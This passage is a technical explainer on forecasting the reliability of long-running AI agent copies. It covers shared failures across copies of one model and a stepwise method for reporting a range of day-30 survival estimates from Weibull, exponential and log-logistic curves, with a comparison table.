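Failures shared by many copies are easy to underestimate. If 100 copies run for 30 days without a failure, they accumulate 3,000 days of exposure to independent failures, enough to support a claim that the MTBF is about 1,000 days. But an outage at the model provider would affect all the copies at once, so their exposure to outages is only 30 days. That is enough to support a claim of at most ten days between outages on average.

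*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found that different models often failed on the same questions, but the median correlation disappeared after adjusting for question difficulty. Severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Copies of one model have more in common than different models do, so an operator running copies should expect at least some shared failures.

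### Reporting a range

An operator can report a forecast without claiming to know how the failure rate changes over time. Suppose 60 runs last up to five days each, 12 of them fail, and the operator wants to forecast survival to day 30.

1. Report what the trial measured. Survival to day 5 is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 88%.
2. Choose shapes that the trial cannot rule out. If the best-fitting k is 1, 12 failures leave a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.7. Include a log-logistic curve as well, because it falls more slowly at long ages.
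3. Extend each curve to day 30. For a Weibull curve, raise the day-5 survival rate to the power 6^k, since 30 days is six times five. For a log-logistic curve, multiply the odds of failure by 6^β.
4. Publish every result, along with the failure definition, the clock, the model and scaffold versions, and any expected events that the trial did not include.
5. Keep some runs going, and set a date for checking the forecast.

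| Curve | Survival to day 30 | Range from the day-5 confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 1.7 | 0.9% | 0.03% to 7% |
| Exponential | 26% | 10% to 47% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 52% | 33% to 69% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 58% | 42% to 72% |

The forecast therefore ranges from almost zero to 72%, and reporting only the constant-hazard figure of 26% would hide most of that uncertainty. A longer trial narrows the range. If half of the runs are still working on day 15, the same four curves give estimates between 11% and 40% for day 30, before allowing for sampling error.
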